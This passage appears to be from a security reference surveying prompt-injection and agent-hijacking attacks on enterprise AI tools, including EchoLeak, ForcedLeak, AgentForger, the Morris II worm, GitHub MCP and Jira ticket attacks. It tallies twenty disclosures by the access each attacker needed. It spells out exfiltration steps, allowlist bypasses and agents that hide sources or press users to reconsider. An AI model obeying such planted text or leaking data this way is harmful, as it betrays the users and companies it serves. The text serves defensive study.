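The employee had to click only once. After that, each time the agent ran, it looked for emails from the attacker's address, carried out the tasks in them and sent back the results.

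The attacker needed no prior access, since anyone can send an employee a link. The attack required the employee to have access to Workspace Agents and at least one connected app. Once the agent was running, the attacker could read and write through the employee's account, as an insider could, without learning the password.

The forged agent also gave the attacker knowledge of the company that an account thief usually lacks. Zenity Labs reports that, in response to one email, the agent searched the employee's mail, chats, files and calendar and returned a map of the company with people, roles, active projects and regular meetings. In later tasks, it found a term sheet for an acquisition, a company-wide list of employees with their pay, and a password that someone had posted in Slack. The agent then used the employee's Teams account to ask colleagues to confirm their logins on a fake Microsoft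 page. Zenity also tested a request to approve a wire transfer of $242,500.

Zenity reported the flaw to OpenAI on June 4, and OpenAI fixed it on June 8. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the fix removed the part of the web address that carried the instructions, and that OpenAI had detected no abuse. Zenity sells security products for agents, and it doesn't report how many attempts the demonstration took. The demonstration presented one of its tasks, the search for passwords, as a graded exercise in data protection. Perhaps the agent would have refused a plainer request, in which case the attacker had less control than the rest of the account suggests.

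### Request forgery and prompt injection

Zenity classes AgentForger as cross-site request forgery, an old type of attack on websites. When a user is logged in to a site, the browser sends proof of the login with each request. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes the usual form, in which someone clicks a bad link or opens a crafted page and unknowingly triggers an action on the site. The site accepts it because the login is genuine. AgentForger worked the same way, except that the unintended action created an agent that could then take thousands of actions of its own.

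The fault was in the website, which treated a click on a link as if the employee had written and sent the request. This put the attacker's words where the user's own request belongs, so even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would have obeyed them. The attack therefore differs from prompt injection, in which a model mistakes material it is reading for a request.

The emailed tasks weren't injection either, though they look more like it. The attacker had written the agent's standing instructions, which told it to obey mail from one address, and the agent followed them. It would have been injection if the forged agent had posted hidden instructions in a shared channel for other employees' assistants to find. The agent had the access to do so, but Zenity aimed the agent's messages at people.

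The distinction matters for defense because OpenAI could close the hole in four days by no longer running text from a link, without needing a model that resists manipulation. Nobody has a comparable fix for prompt injection. Zenity also found that the builder let ordinary written instructions change the approval settings, a weakness that is harder to classify. If a prompt can make an agent turn off its own approval step, the step offers little protection against either attack.

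Other outsiders do gain access by injection. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a later talk by Bargury, presents attacks in which an outsider fully compromises an assistant. He reports that the attacks on ChatGPT, Copilot Studio, Cursor and Salesforce Einstein required no click by the user.

### Email that spreads itself

Self-spreading email sends an outsider's text under an insider's name. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), using email assistants they had built for the purpose. They named their worm Morris II, after a program that spread across the internet in 1988.

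The attacker emails someone whose assistant keeps old messages in a searchable store and consults them when it drafts replies. In the email, the attacker instructs the assistant to copy these instructions, along with private details from the mailbox, into whatever it writes. When the user later gets an unrelated message, the assistant searches the store for background, finds the attacker's email and drafts a reply that includes the instructions. Once the reply is sent, the recipient's assistant stores it, and the process can start again there.

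Suppose Dana's assistant is the first to catch the worm and its next reply goes to Marek. The first email came from a stranger, and a system that labels mail by its sender would have marked it as untrusted. The copy reaches Marek from Dana's real account. If the system looks only at the sender, it will label the copy as trusted, although a stranger wrote the words. The attacker still has no account and can't sign in anywhere, but the text has gained one of the main advantages of an insider's message. (A single agent can make a similar mistake with its own memory, if it saves an outsider's text and later treats the entry as trusted.)

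An attacker with a stolen account doesn't have to begin as an outsider, since even the first email carries an insider's name. But Morris II required no existing access, because an email from a stranger was enough to start it.

The demonstration shows that the mechanism works with assistants of that design, but not how far such a worm would travel in a real company. For each hop, the assistant must retrieve the right old message, the model must copy the instructions intact, and the reply must go out without anyone deleting them. The worm probably won't get far if users check their drafts before sending, but it has a better chance where assistants send replies automatically. The demonstration also used models from early 2024, and newer ones may be harder to manipulate in this way.

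### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company said in its initial report, published five days later, that the thieves had used one of its internal AI tools in the process. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea has denied it, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

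Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, reports that the attack began in June, when an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold and move its cryptocurrency, clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered version of a common developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. This ended the attackers' access, but they had already learned what the engineer did and who the engineer's colleagues were.

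In September the attackers got access again through a second engineer. Someone posing as a project director approached the engineer on a real job-hunting site. A fake HR representative held the first interview and shared a social media account with personal photos to build trust. Near the end of the second interview, the engineer downloaded a coding assignment onto a work computer, and malicious code in it ran during setup. The engineer's security software didn't detect it.

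On October 20, the attackers used this engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take over the computers of two more employees, one of them the engineer from June. That engineer's computer held a token, a digital pass that let its holder deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the attackers logged on to the third engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy their own program and triggered the theft. Five wallets sent out 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes. According to AsiaOne, the last unauthorized transfer came almost four hours after the first.

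Nobody has established that prompt injection played any part. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, but the published accounts don't explain what they did with the tool or what it was able to do. At least three explanations fit:

- The attackers used the tool as the second engineer, and it had enough access to run commands on colleagues' computers. This would resemble Bargury's use of Copilot and would need no injection.
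- They planted instructions somewhere that the tool read while it was working for the other two engineers. This would be indirect prompt injection from a stolen insider's position.
- They exploited an ordinary software flaw in the tool or stole its credentials, in which case the AI model may have had little to do with it.

Muncaster reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. That may point to the first explanation, that the tool had too much access, but a careful company would make the same changes after an injection. Injection is therefore only a possibility here. Settling the question would require a record of what the tool was asked to do and from whose account.

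The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* has an on-page headline about hackers turning the company's AI "into a weapon", which goes further than the evidence. The expert, Ori Segal, runs Cybore, which makes software for detecting suspicious activity in video calls. He is more careful, saying that the AI tool was the only new element. The attackers could have carried out the other steps without any AI model. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that Binance's account of the theft is still subject to investigation and independent review, and that it doesn't establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft.

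Segal also points out that a fake interview might give a thief more time than other tricks, because an employee who begins to suspect the coding assignment can't report it without admitting that they looked for another job on a company laptop. He has no information that this happened at Binance, but the attackers kept their access through the second engineer from September until at least October 20, whereas Binance had caught the June intrusion and replaced the computer. Segal advises companies to promise in advance that they won't punish anyone for reporting a suspicious assignment.

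## Vendors, customers and strangers who can write in

An attacker who only wants to put text in front of an AI assistant often doesn't need to break into anything, because companies give out addresses and web forms so that outsiders can write to them. The thieves who robbed Binance, by contrast, spent months getting into employees' computers.

### One email to Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Only people inside the organization can use it. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could still steal data through Copilot by sending an employee one email. Microsoft finished a fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published the attack in June under the name EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak',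 the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how it worked:

1. The attacker emails an employee from any address. The instructions in the email appear to address the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets them through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant text and retrieves part of the email along with internal material.
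3. Copilot follows the instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into the web address of an image. An unusual link format keeps Microsoft's software from removing the address.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It accepts images only from approved sites, so the attacker uses the address of a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. That service passes the request, stolen text included, to the attacker's server.

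The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attacker also told Copilot never to refer to the email, so the answer didn't cite it.

The employee did have to ask Copilot something, and Copilot's search had to find the email. Many such search systems turn each piece of text into a point in a mathematical space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and fetch the pieces nearest to the question. A short email occupies one point, so only a few questions will retrieve it. An attacker could study the employee and guess what they would ask, but Ravia expected this to work fairly poorly. Aim Labs instead wrote one long email for Copilot to split into many pieces. Each part had a heading that presented it as a guide to a common personnel topic, such as leave of absence, and each repeated the instructions. These headings would suit almost any employer, so the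 attacker needed no inside knowledge. Aim Labs reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often.

Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe the theft as "remote, unauthenticated," and the attacker needed no foothold. Aim Labs gives two different accounts of whether a company could have prevented it. Ravia wrote that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting would have helped. But according to Aim Security's Q&A page, also titled *EchoLeak*, organizations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. If that setting worked, the attacker would have needed an internal mailbox, which would have stopped a stranger but not a colleague or someone using a colleague's stolen account. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

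An article from the Cloud Security Alliance describes SearchLeak, a 2026 attack on the same product, Copilot. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too. An outsider could get emails and files out of Copilot after an employee clicked on one link. The attacker put the instructions in the link's address, so SearchLeak is closer to AgentForger than to EchoLeak, but it too required no account.

### An issue on GitHub

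The GitHub attack that Chang and colleagues reviewed comes from Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting language models to data and tools. In the demonstration, a user had connected the Claude Desktop app to a GitHub account through MCP. The account held several private projects and a public one, a Pacman game.

The attacker opened an issue on the game, which required only a free account. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent published a pull request containing details from the private projects, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

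This attack required little of the attacker, but it worked only if the agent's login reached both public and private projects, the user sent the agent to the issues, and the agent's actions ran unchecked. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each action by default, but Invariant Labs says that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers could avoid the attack by checking what the agent does. The project's owner could also have read the public issue first, but people ask an agent to go through their issues to avoid reading them themselves.

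Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't solve the problem alone, because its server worked correctly. It recommends limiting an agent to one project per session, and sells software that enforces this. In August 2025, GitHub began scanning agents' tool calls that involve public projects for passwords and other credentials (GitHub, 2025). That blocks one common way for secrets to leak, but it presumably wouldn't have stopped this leak, because a salary isn't a credential.

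### Where companies ask for text

The attackers in these two cases had no dealings with their victims. Companies also have channels for people who already deal with them or might soon.

| Channel | What the sender needs first | Does a person see the text before the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Support ticket | Anything from an email address to an invited account, depending on the help desk | Often not, if staff ask an agent to summarize new tickets |
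| Sales form | Nothing, if the form is on a public website | Often not, because the form writes straight into the customer database |
| Invoice | The address of the accounts department, and usually a real order or a good imitation of one | Not if an agent sorts the incoming invoices |
| Job application | A vacancy | Not if an agent screens the candidates |
| Calendar invitation | The recipient's address | Not always, because some calendars add invitations before anyone answers them |
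| Shared document | Permission to edit or comment | Someone has probably read the first version, but perhaps not the later changes |

A person who reads the text first may not see everything the agent processes. A CV can contain white text on a white background, and a calendar entry may show only its title until someone opens it.

Invoices pose a different problem because they are supposed to contain instructions to pay a certain amount into a certain account. Chang and colleagues give the example of an invoice with a planted instruction that applies only if the user asks the agent to pay. If the agent only summarizes the invoice, it does nothing unusual, and an employee who checks the summary finds nothing wrong. The attack begins when the user later asks the agent to pay. A real supplier knows that this request will probably come, but an impostor can guess that too.

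### Support tickets

Atlassian's Jira Service Management is help-desk software. Customers file tickets through a web portal, and the company's staff answer them. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol*, a report for the security company Cato Networks, demonstrated this attack:

1. Someone outside the company files a support ticket containing hidden instructions.
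2. A support engineer asks an AI model to deal with the ticket. The model connects to Jira through Atlassian's MCP server and works with the engineer's permissions.
3. The model follows the instructions and collects internal data that the customer has no right to see.
4. It writes the data into the ticket, where the customer reads it.

The attacker collects the data from the ticket they filed, as Costello did in ServiceNow. Costello started from an account inside the company, while this attacker only has to be a customer.

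Whether the customer had to be a real one depends on the help desk's settings, and Waizel and colleagues don't say which they used. Atlassian's *Set up and manage help center access* describes several:

- **Invitation only.** Staff create the customer accounts, and the help desk doesn't process emails from anyone it can't identify. An attacker must be a real customer, deceive someone into creating an account, or steal a customer's login.
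- **Approved email domains.** Only people with addresses at certain organizations can get an account. Any employee of a client might qualify, including one who has nothing to do with the contract.
- **Open sign-up.** Anyone can create an account by signing up or sending an email.
- **No login.** Anyone can send a request after giving an email address. To read the request afterwards, they have to set a password and log in.

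With either of the last two settings, a stranger can take the customer's role. Even without a login requirement, Cato's attacker would have to create an account to collect the data from the ticket, but accounts are free.

Waizel and colleagues point out that an ordinary web search finds many companies' service portals. That makes targets easy to find, but it doesn't show how many of those portals accept tickets from strangers.

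Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs published a related attack in August 2025 that didn't require the portal, according to Snyk (2025). Willison explains in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* that companies often connect Jira to Zendesk, another help-desk product, so that a support email automatically becomes a Jira ticket. In Simakov's attack, a developer's coding agent, Cursor, read the ticket and followed its instructions to find a secret in the company's code and send it to a website.

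The secret went to the attacker's website, so the attacker needed only an email address and never had to log in to read the ticket. The attacker had also encoded the instructions to look like part of an error report. A support worker who opened the ticket first would have seen a string of meaningless characters, like those in many genuine reports.

### A sales form and a five-dollar domain

Salesforce sells a database for tracking customers and Agentforce, a platform for AI agents that work with it. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's website and stores each visitor's answers as a lead, the record of a possible customer. Noma Labs' *ForcedLeak* (2025) describes how an attacker could use the form to steal other people's records. Noma Labs reported the flaw to Salesforce in July 2025 and published it in September.

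The form's name fields held only 40 or 80 characters, too few for an attack, but its description field held 42,000. Noma Labs used the description field to submit a numbered list of questions from an invented lead called Alice Bob. The list included a request for other leads' email addresses and ended with an instruction to add an image whose web address contained them. When an employee had Agentforce deal with the lead, the agent answered the questions, and loading the image sent the addresses to Noma Labs' server.

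Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but one of them had expired. Anyone could buy it for as little as $5, and Noma Labs bought it (The Hacker News, 2025).

Alice Bob didn't have to be a real customer, or even a real person. A sales form is for people who don't have a relationship with the company yet, so asking them to prove one would defeat its purpose.

The attack depended on what the employee asked. Noma Labs worked out a request that a salesperson could plausibly write and that would make the agent process the planted text: check this lead, answer their questions and draft an email with the results. Noma Labs doesn't report whether the attack also worked with a vaguer request, such as a summary of the day's leads. It also hadn't hidden its questions, so an employee who read the description first might have wondered why a customer wanted to know how many leads the company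 had.

Salesforce took back the expired domain and stopped Agentforce from sending output to untrusted web addresses. These measures restrict where the agent can send data, but strangers can still submit text to it. In April 2026 CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reported that Capsule Security had found further flaws in Salesforce's and Microsoft's products that allowed attacks through forms. Both companies have patched them. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the Agentforce attack again began with a public lead form that required no login. This time the agent sent the leads' data by email, which a restriction on web addresses wouldn't prevent. In the Microsoft case, text in a SharePoint form could make Copilot email customer data to the attacker.

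### Shared files and breached vendors

Suppose Dana's company and its packaging supplier keep their delivery schedule in a shared spreadsheet that the supplier's account manager can edit. Dana read the file when the supplier first shared it, and her assistant has checked it for new dates every Monday since. If the account manager adds hidden instructions next month, the assistant will read them at its next check, even though Dana approved only the version she saw.

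An outside editor can change a shared file at any time, whereas an ordinary email stays as the sender wrote it. The researcher who kept rewriting Ash's constitution on GitHub had this advantage. An editor can also plant instructions just before the assistant usually checks the file and delete them afterwards. The instructions would probably remain in the file's version history, but someone would have to look there to find them.

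If Dana's company hosts the file, it can withdraw the supplier's right to edit, but anything the supplier has already written stays until someone removes it. If the supplier hosts the file, Dana's company can't stop the edits and can only keep its assistant from opening the file. People who are only allowed to comment can also plant text if the assistant reads comments.

A breach at the supplier gives a stranger all of this. A thief who takes over the account manager's account can edit the schedule without attacking Dana's company. The thief is still an outsider, unless the account manager also has a guest account at Dana's company. Dana's security team may see nothing odd, because the suspicious login happened at the supplier and the edit came from the usual account. They may not learn of the breach until the supplier discovers it and tells them.

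Waizel and colleagues describe a similar chain of events in a scenario they didn't test. A company lets a partner file requests for product improvements. A thief takes over the partner's email account and files a request with hidden instructions. When a product manager later uses an AI tool to reply, the tool comments on every open Jira issue with a link to a fake internal page. The next day an engineer clicks the link, and malware gives the thief a way into the company.

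The first half of this scenario is close to what Cato demonstrated with an ordinary ticket. The second half is less convincing, because Waizel and colleagues don't explain how opening the page would install anything. They do show that the partner only needed to be able to file requests, because the remaining steps used the product manager's permissions.

### Sellers who write for the agent

A seller is allowed to describe its own product, so it can plant instructions in the description for a customer's agent to read, without breaking into any system or impersonating anyone. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on proactive agents, which offer suggestions without waiting for a request each time.

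In one task, the user needs an API gateway, software that manages requests between programs. Three products meet the user's basic requirements. The attacker sells one of them, Rivo, and controls only some text attached to Rivo's listing. The attacker can't see the user's notes, change the listed facts or give the agent new permissions. In the planted text, the attacker tells the agent to keep Rivo as the final choice, connect Rivo to whatever the agent knows about the user, and offer to help with the next steps. The agent makes a proposal, and a second language model, playing the user, decides whether to accept it.

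The researchers ran 144 such cases in each of three test environments, once with neutral text and once with the full injection. GPT-5 was the agent, and six models served in turn as the user. The table gives the average share of cases in which the user chose the attacker's product.

| Environment | How the agent works | Neutral text | Full injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | It can open the user's notes | 9.5% | 86.9% |
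| TGL | A separate component decides when it should step in | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | It retrieves memories of earlier conversations | 27.0% | 60.6% |

The injection raised the share for every combination of environment and simulated user. In a third of the cases, the attacker's product was usable but worse and more expensive than its rivals. No simulated user chose it with neutral text, but between 12.5% and 89.6% did with the injection, depending on the environment and the model.

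Much of the effect came from the agent's knowledge of the user. With GPT-5 in both roles in PARE, telling the agent to promote the product led to a sale in 43.8% of cases. Also telling it to connect the product to the user's circumstances raised this to 79.9%. An outsider usually lacks an insider's knowledge of the victim, and the seller never knew these circumstances, but the agent looked them up and used them on the seller's behalf. The simulated users rejected every replayed proposal that got their configuration wrong, including a long one.

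Another test used 25 longer conversations, some of them about requests from companies the user already dealt with. In one, a software vendor called PlainText wants to publish a thank-you sentence that the user once sent to its support staff. The user sees an ordinary notice, but the agent also reads hidden data attached to it, in which the vendor has forged a saved user preference for agreeing. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, the user refused, and the agent asked them to reconsider. It accepted the decision only after the user refused again. Without the planted text, the agent drafted the refusal immediately.

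In these conversations, the injection changed the agents' advice more reliably than the users' decisions. Across five pairings of models, the agents recommended the vendor's goal in their first reply far more often with the injection. In one pairing, they went from recommending it in none of the 25 conversations to recommending it in all of them. The rate of full consent rose in three pairings, by at most 16 percentage points, fell in one and stayed at zero in another.

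All the users were language models, which may be easier or harder to persuade than people, so these figures can't predict real sales. The study doesn't show how much an honest sales pitch would have achieved, because it compares the injection only with neutral text and partial versions of itself. The effects were smaller but still large with five other agents, where average acceptance rose from 22–34% to 54–62%. Newer models may resist better.

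The added harm in this attack is a worse decision, such as 154 hours of engineering work for Rivo when a better product would have taken about 134. No data leaves the user's control. The attacker's text is also hard to keep away from the agent, which can't compare products without reading what their sellers write.

### Notifications on a phone

Fadilpašić (June 2026) reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that attackers could take over Google's assistant Gemini through notifications on an Android phone. The attacker only has to send the victim a message that produces a notification.

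The access an attacker needs depends on the app. A stranger can generally send a WhatsApp message with just the victim's phone number, but a Slack message must come from a colleague, a guest, or someone at another company with a shared channel or conversation. An assistant that reads every notification can be attacked through whichever app is easiest to send a message in, so an employer gains little by carefully controlling its Slack workspace if the same assistant also reads WhatsApp notifications.

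The notification appears on the screen, so the owner may well see it before Gemini does. But phones often shorten long messages, and people dismiss or ignore many notifications.

### Being expected

A real relationship gives an attacker more write access in only some of these cases. An invitation-only help desk accepts tickets only from existing customers, and a shared spreadsheet accepts edits only from people with permission. A stranger has to win the company's business, deceive someone or steal a login to write to either. Anyone can write to a public sales form, an open help desk or an ordinary mailbox, so a relationship adds no write access there.

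An apparent customer, real or invented, gets attention because employees have to deal with leads and tickets, and sooner or later an employee will probably ask an agent to process them. Nobody was expecting the EchoLeak email, so Aim Labs had to cover many topics in the hope that one would match a question. Noma Labs needed only one form, because in its demonstration an employee asked for the lead, Alice Bob, by name.

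An expected message can also contain requests without seeming strange. Chang and colleagues point out that an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address is part of the text if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to do what the document says. Employees who ask an agent to "handle" a ticket or "answer" a lead are closer to the second case. They have asked the agent to act on an outsider's requests, and it must decide which ones are reasonable.

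Genuine suppliers and clients still have some advantages over impostors. They know the order numbers, a phone call would confirm who they are, and they can wait months before changing a file. A company can make impostors' work harder by accepting tickets only from verified customers, though this inconveniences new ones. It can't restrict a sales form in the same way without turning away the strangers it hopes to sell to.

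## How many demonstrated exploits depend on prior access

The attacks on Slack AI and ServiceNow began from an account inside the victim's organization, while EchoLeak began with an email from a stranger. There seems to be no published count of how many prompt injection exploits require prior access. Researchers have sorted exploits by how the injected text arrives, how it works and how much damage it does, but not by what the attacker needed beforehand. The small count of twenty disclosures below suggests that most published exploits would work for a stranger. For at least half of those that need an account, the summary leaves out that requirement.

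### What others have counted

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting the exploits that depend on prior access. It lists 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and compares each with the stages of a malware attack, from getting in to doing damage. One column records how the malicious text got in, for example through a web page, an email or a calendar invitation.

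That column roughly indicates who could have carried out each attack. Eight of the 36 entries list a web page as the only channel. Slack AI is the only entry whose channel plainly belongs to a closed workspace, although one attack on the coding tool Cursor started from a message on either Slack or GitHub. Other entries are harder to sort, such as "Jira ticket", which could come from a colleague, a paying customer or, as in Simakov's attack on Cursor, anyone with an email address.

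Brodt and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's relationship to the victim, but they distinguish only between an attacker who uses the AI application and one who plants text for it to read. A colleague and a stranger who both plant text are therefore in the same class. Their first stage, initial access, starts when the attacker acts to deliver the text, such as by sending an invitation, so a login the attacker already had comes before any of the stages.

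Other schemes leave out prior access too. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, proposes a standard record with seven components, including the harmless-looking document that carries the instructions and the route by which stolen data returns. None of the seven describes what the attacker could do beforehand. The component called privilege escalation describes what the attacker gets the agent to do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection techniques, mentions a scheme by Hong and colleagues that does sort attacks by the attacker's access. However, that scheme covers jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safety training, and much of the access is to the model itself, such as the ability to retrain it.

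Chang and colleagues labeled six public cases by whether the system trusted the source of the text. The system trusted the source in only one, a poisoned skill. An outsider can write such a skill, so counting trusted sources doesn't measure how many attackers were insiders.

Vulnerability databases don't make these exploits easy to count. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. The advisories have no standard field for whether a language model was involved, so nobody can simply filter for the relevant ones. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) assembled a set of such flaws, but sorted them by type of weakness and severity rather than by whether the attacker needed prior access.

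### A rule for a small count

The count below covers twenty disclosures from 2024 to 2026. Each names a product, shows a working attack and has a public write-up by the people who found it. Thirteen come from Brodt and colleagues' list and seven from other sources. The sample has only one disclosure per product, because otherwise ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot would make up much of it. It excludes attacks in which the attacker types directly into the application, and attacks such as AgentForger, in which a link fills in the user's own request.

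The table records three things about each disclosure:

1. The access that the researchers used in their demonstration.
2. The minimum foothold, judged from the route they demonstrated and the product's documented settings. Routes that they only suggested don't count. An ordinary email address or a website of the attacker's own is not a foothold.
3. Whether the headline or the summary at the top mentions the foothold. It has to mention an account, a membership or a relationship. It isn't enough to name the place where the text goes, such as a GitHub issue.

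An assumption is quiet if the attack needs an account, a membership or a relationship and the summary leaves this out.

### Who could have planted the text in Rovo

Atlassian's Rovo is an AI agent that works across the company's products, including Jira and the document system Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in 2026, describes an attack in four steps:

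1. A user uploads a file called "Backlog Guide", which contains hidden instructions, and asks Rovo to organize their Jira tickets.
2. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence for relevant material.
3. Following the hidden instructions, Rovo adds the contents of tickets and documents to a web address on the attacker's site, then opens the address with its tool for fetching pages.
4. The attacker reads the data in the site's logs.

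Rovo didn't ask the user to approve anything. The attack worked even when an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organization, because that setting doesn't remove the tool that opens pages. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on May 23. Atlassian thanked PromptArmor and assigned a case number, but didn't reply to more than two months of follow-ups. Rovo was still vulnerable when the article appeared.

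PromptArmor made the file and played the user, so the demonstration alone doesn't show who the attacker would be. The company points out that people often find files online and upload them. It adds that the attack doesn't depend on where the instructions come from and names support tickets, web pages and connected services as other possible sources. Different people can write in each:

| Where the instructions are | Who could put them there | Foothold |
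|---|---|---|
| A file the user finds online | Anyone who can publish a file | None |
| A web page, if search is on | Anyone with a website | None |
| A support ticket | Anyone with an email address, or only invited customers, depending on the help desk | None, or a customer relationship |
| A connected service | Whoever can write in that service | None for a mailbox, an account for a chat workspace |

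The minimum foothold is none, because a stranger can publish a file for people to find. PromptArmor's summary doesn't mention the attacker's access, but this doesn't count as a quiet assumption because the attack requires no prior access. If PromptArmor had shown the attack only through tickets at an invitation-only help desk, the attacker would have to be a customer, and the same summary would count as quiet.

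An attack marked "None" can still be hard to aim. A stranger who publishes a poisoned guide can't control who uploads it and could wait a long time for someone at a particular company to do so. A colleague of Dana's could send her the file and recommend it.

### Twenty disclosures

The rows that need some foothold come first.

| Product | Access used in the demonstration | Minimum foothold | Does the headline or summary state it? |
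|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI (2024) | Full member posting in a public channel | Full member | Doubtful |
| ServiceNow Now Assist (2025) | Low-privileged account that can file tickets | The same | Doubtful |
| Jira Service Management (2025) | Customer filing a ticket | Free customer account, if sign-up is open | Doubtful |
| GitHub's MCP server (2025) | GitHub account | Free account | No |
| GitLab Duo (2025) | GitLab account | Free account | No |
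| GitHub Copilot Chat, "CamoLeak" (2025) | GitHub account | Free account | No |
| ChatGPT's memory (2024) | Web page | None | Nothing to state |
| Claude Computer Use (2024) | Web page | None | Nothing to state |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, "EchoLeak" (2025) | Email | None | Nothing to state |
| Salesforce Agentforce, "ForcedLeak" (2025) | Public sales form | None | Nothing to state |
| Google Assistant (2025) | Calendar invitation | None | Nothing to state |
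| Devin, a coding agent (2025) | Web page | None | Nothing to state |
| Cursor, through Jira (2025) | Support email that becomes a ticket | None | Nothing to state |
| Windsurf, a coding tool (2025) | Source code the victim opens | None | Nothing to state |
| Google Antigravity, a coding tool (2025) | Web page | None | Nothing to state |
| Google Gemini Enterprise (2025) | Shared document, invitation or email | None | Nothing to state |
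| Superhuman AI, an email assistant (2026) | Email | None | Nothing to state |
| Claude Cowork (2026) | Skill file the victim installs | None | Nothing to state |
| Notion AI (2026) | Document the victim uploads | None | Nothing to state |
| Atlassian Rovo (2026) | File the victim uploads | None | Nothing to state |

Fourteen of the twenty need no foothold. Four need an account that anyone can open, and two need an account inside the victim's organization.

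Two of these minimums are debatable. PromptArmor thought an outsider's poisoned PDF would probably work against Slack AI. If so, that attack needed no foothold either, and the number that needed none rises from fourteen to fifteen. If the help desk is invitation-only, the Jira attack needs a real customer relationship instead of a free account. The number of attacks that need more than a free account is therefore between one and three.

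Three reports clearly do not state up front what access the attacker needs. Invariant Labs opens its article by saying that an attacker can hijack an agent "via a malicious GitHub Issue" and explains only later that anyone on GitHub can file one. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* begins by saying that a hidden comment was enough to make GitLab's assistant leak private code. The summary of Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes the theft of code and secrets from private projects but doesn't mention an account or say where the attacker writes.

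The three doubtful cases could raise the number of quiet assumptions from three to six, out of twenty disclosures, six of which need a foothold. One is PromptArmor's Slack article, whose subheading mentions only "attackers". Its introduction refers to "an attacker with access to Slack", which could mean a member of the victim's workspace or anyone who uses Slack. The introduction later explains that the attacker posts in a public channel, but not that posting there requires an account in the workspace. The table also counts the ServiceNow and Jira articles as doubtful and leaves their summaries unrated.

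Most of these omissions matter little. Most readers who know GitHub also know that filing an issue requires an account and that creating an account takes a few minutes. Excluding cases that require only a free account, there are at most two unstated assumptions of prior access, possibly in the Slack AI and ServiceNow exploits. A reader who missed the assumption in either case would be badly wrong about who could carry out the attack.

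Researchers tend to say so when an attacker needs no prior access, which makes sense because an attack open to anyone is more alarming. Reddy and Gujral's abstract on EchoLeak includes the word "unauthenticated", and Legit Security's headline on GitLab Duo includes "remote". A summary that doesn't mention access is therefore weak evidence that no account is necessary.

### What twenty disclosures can't show

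The coding is this reference's own, and another reader might code some rows differently. The count also depends on which disclosure represents each product. If the Cursor row had used the attack that starts from a message on Slack or GitHub, seven disclosures instead of six might have needed an account.

A larger problem is that researchers choose which attacks to publish. PromptArmor and Legit Security account for at least six of the twenty, and both sell security products. An attack that works for a stranger gets a higher severity rating and more press coverage than one that only a colleague could attempt. Bounty rules probably influence the choice too. Willison noted in November 2025 that Google listed data theft and code execution through Antigravity's browser agent as known issues, which made them ineligible for rewards. Slack and ServiceNow both responded to reports of insider attacks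 by saying the behavior was intended, and a researcher who expects that answer may test something else. The two insider cases in twenty therefore don't show how many such attacks are possible.

Insiders as well as strangers can attempt the fourteen attacks with a minimum foothold of none. For example, a colleague of Dana's could send the EchoLeak email as easily as a stranger could. The sample doesn't show which group would succeed more often.

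### The privileges field in a severity score

Security teams often use CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, and one field of the score covers prior access. *Privileges Required*, a page from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the field's three values. None means the attacker has no authorization before the attack. Low means the attacker has basic capabilities, typically limited to the settings and resources of one ordinary user. High means the attacker has significant control over the vulnerable system, as an administrator does.

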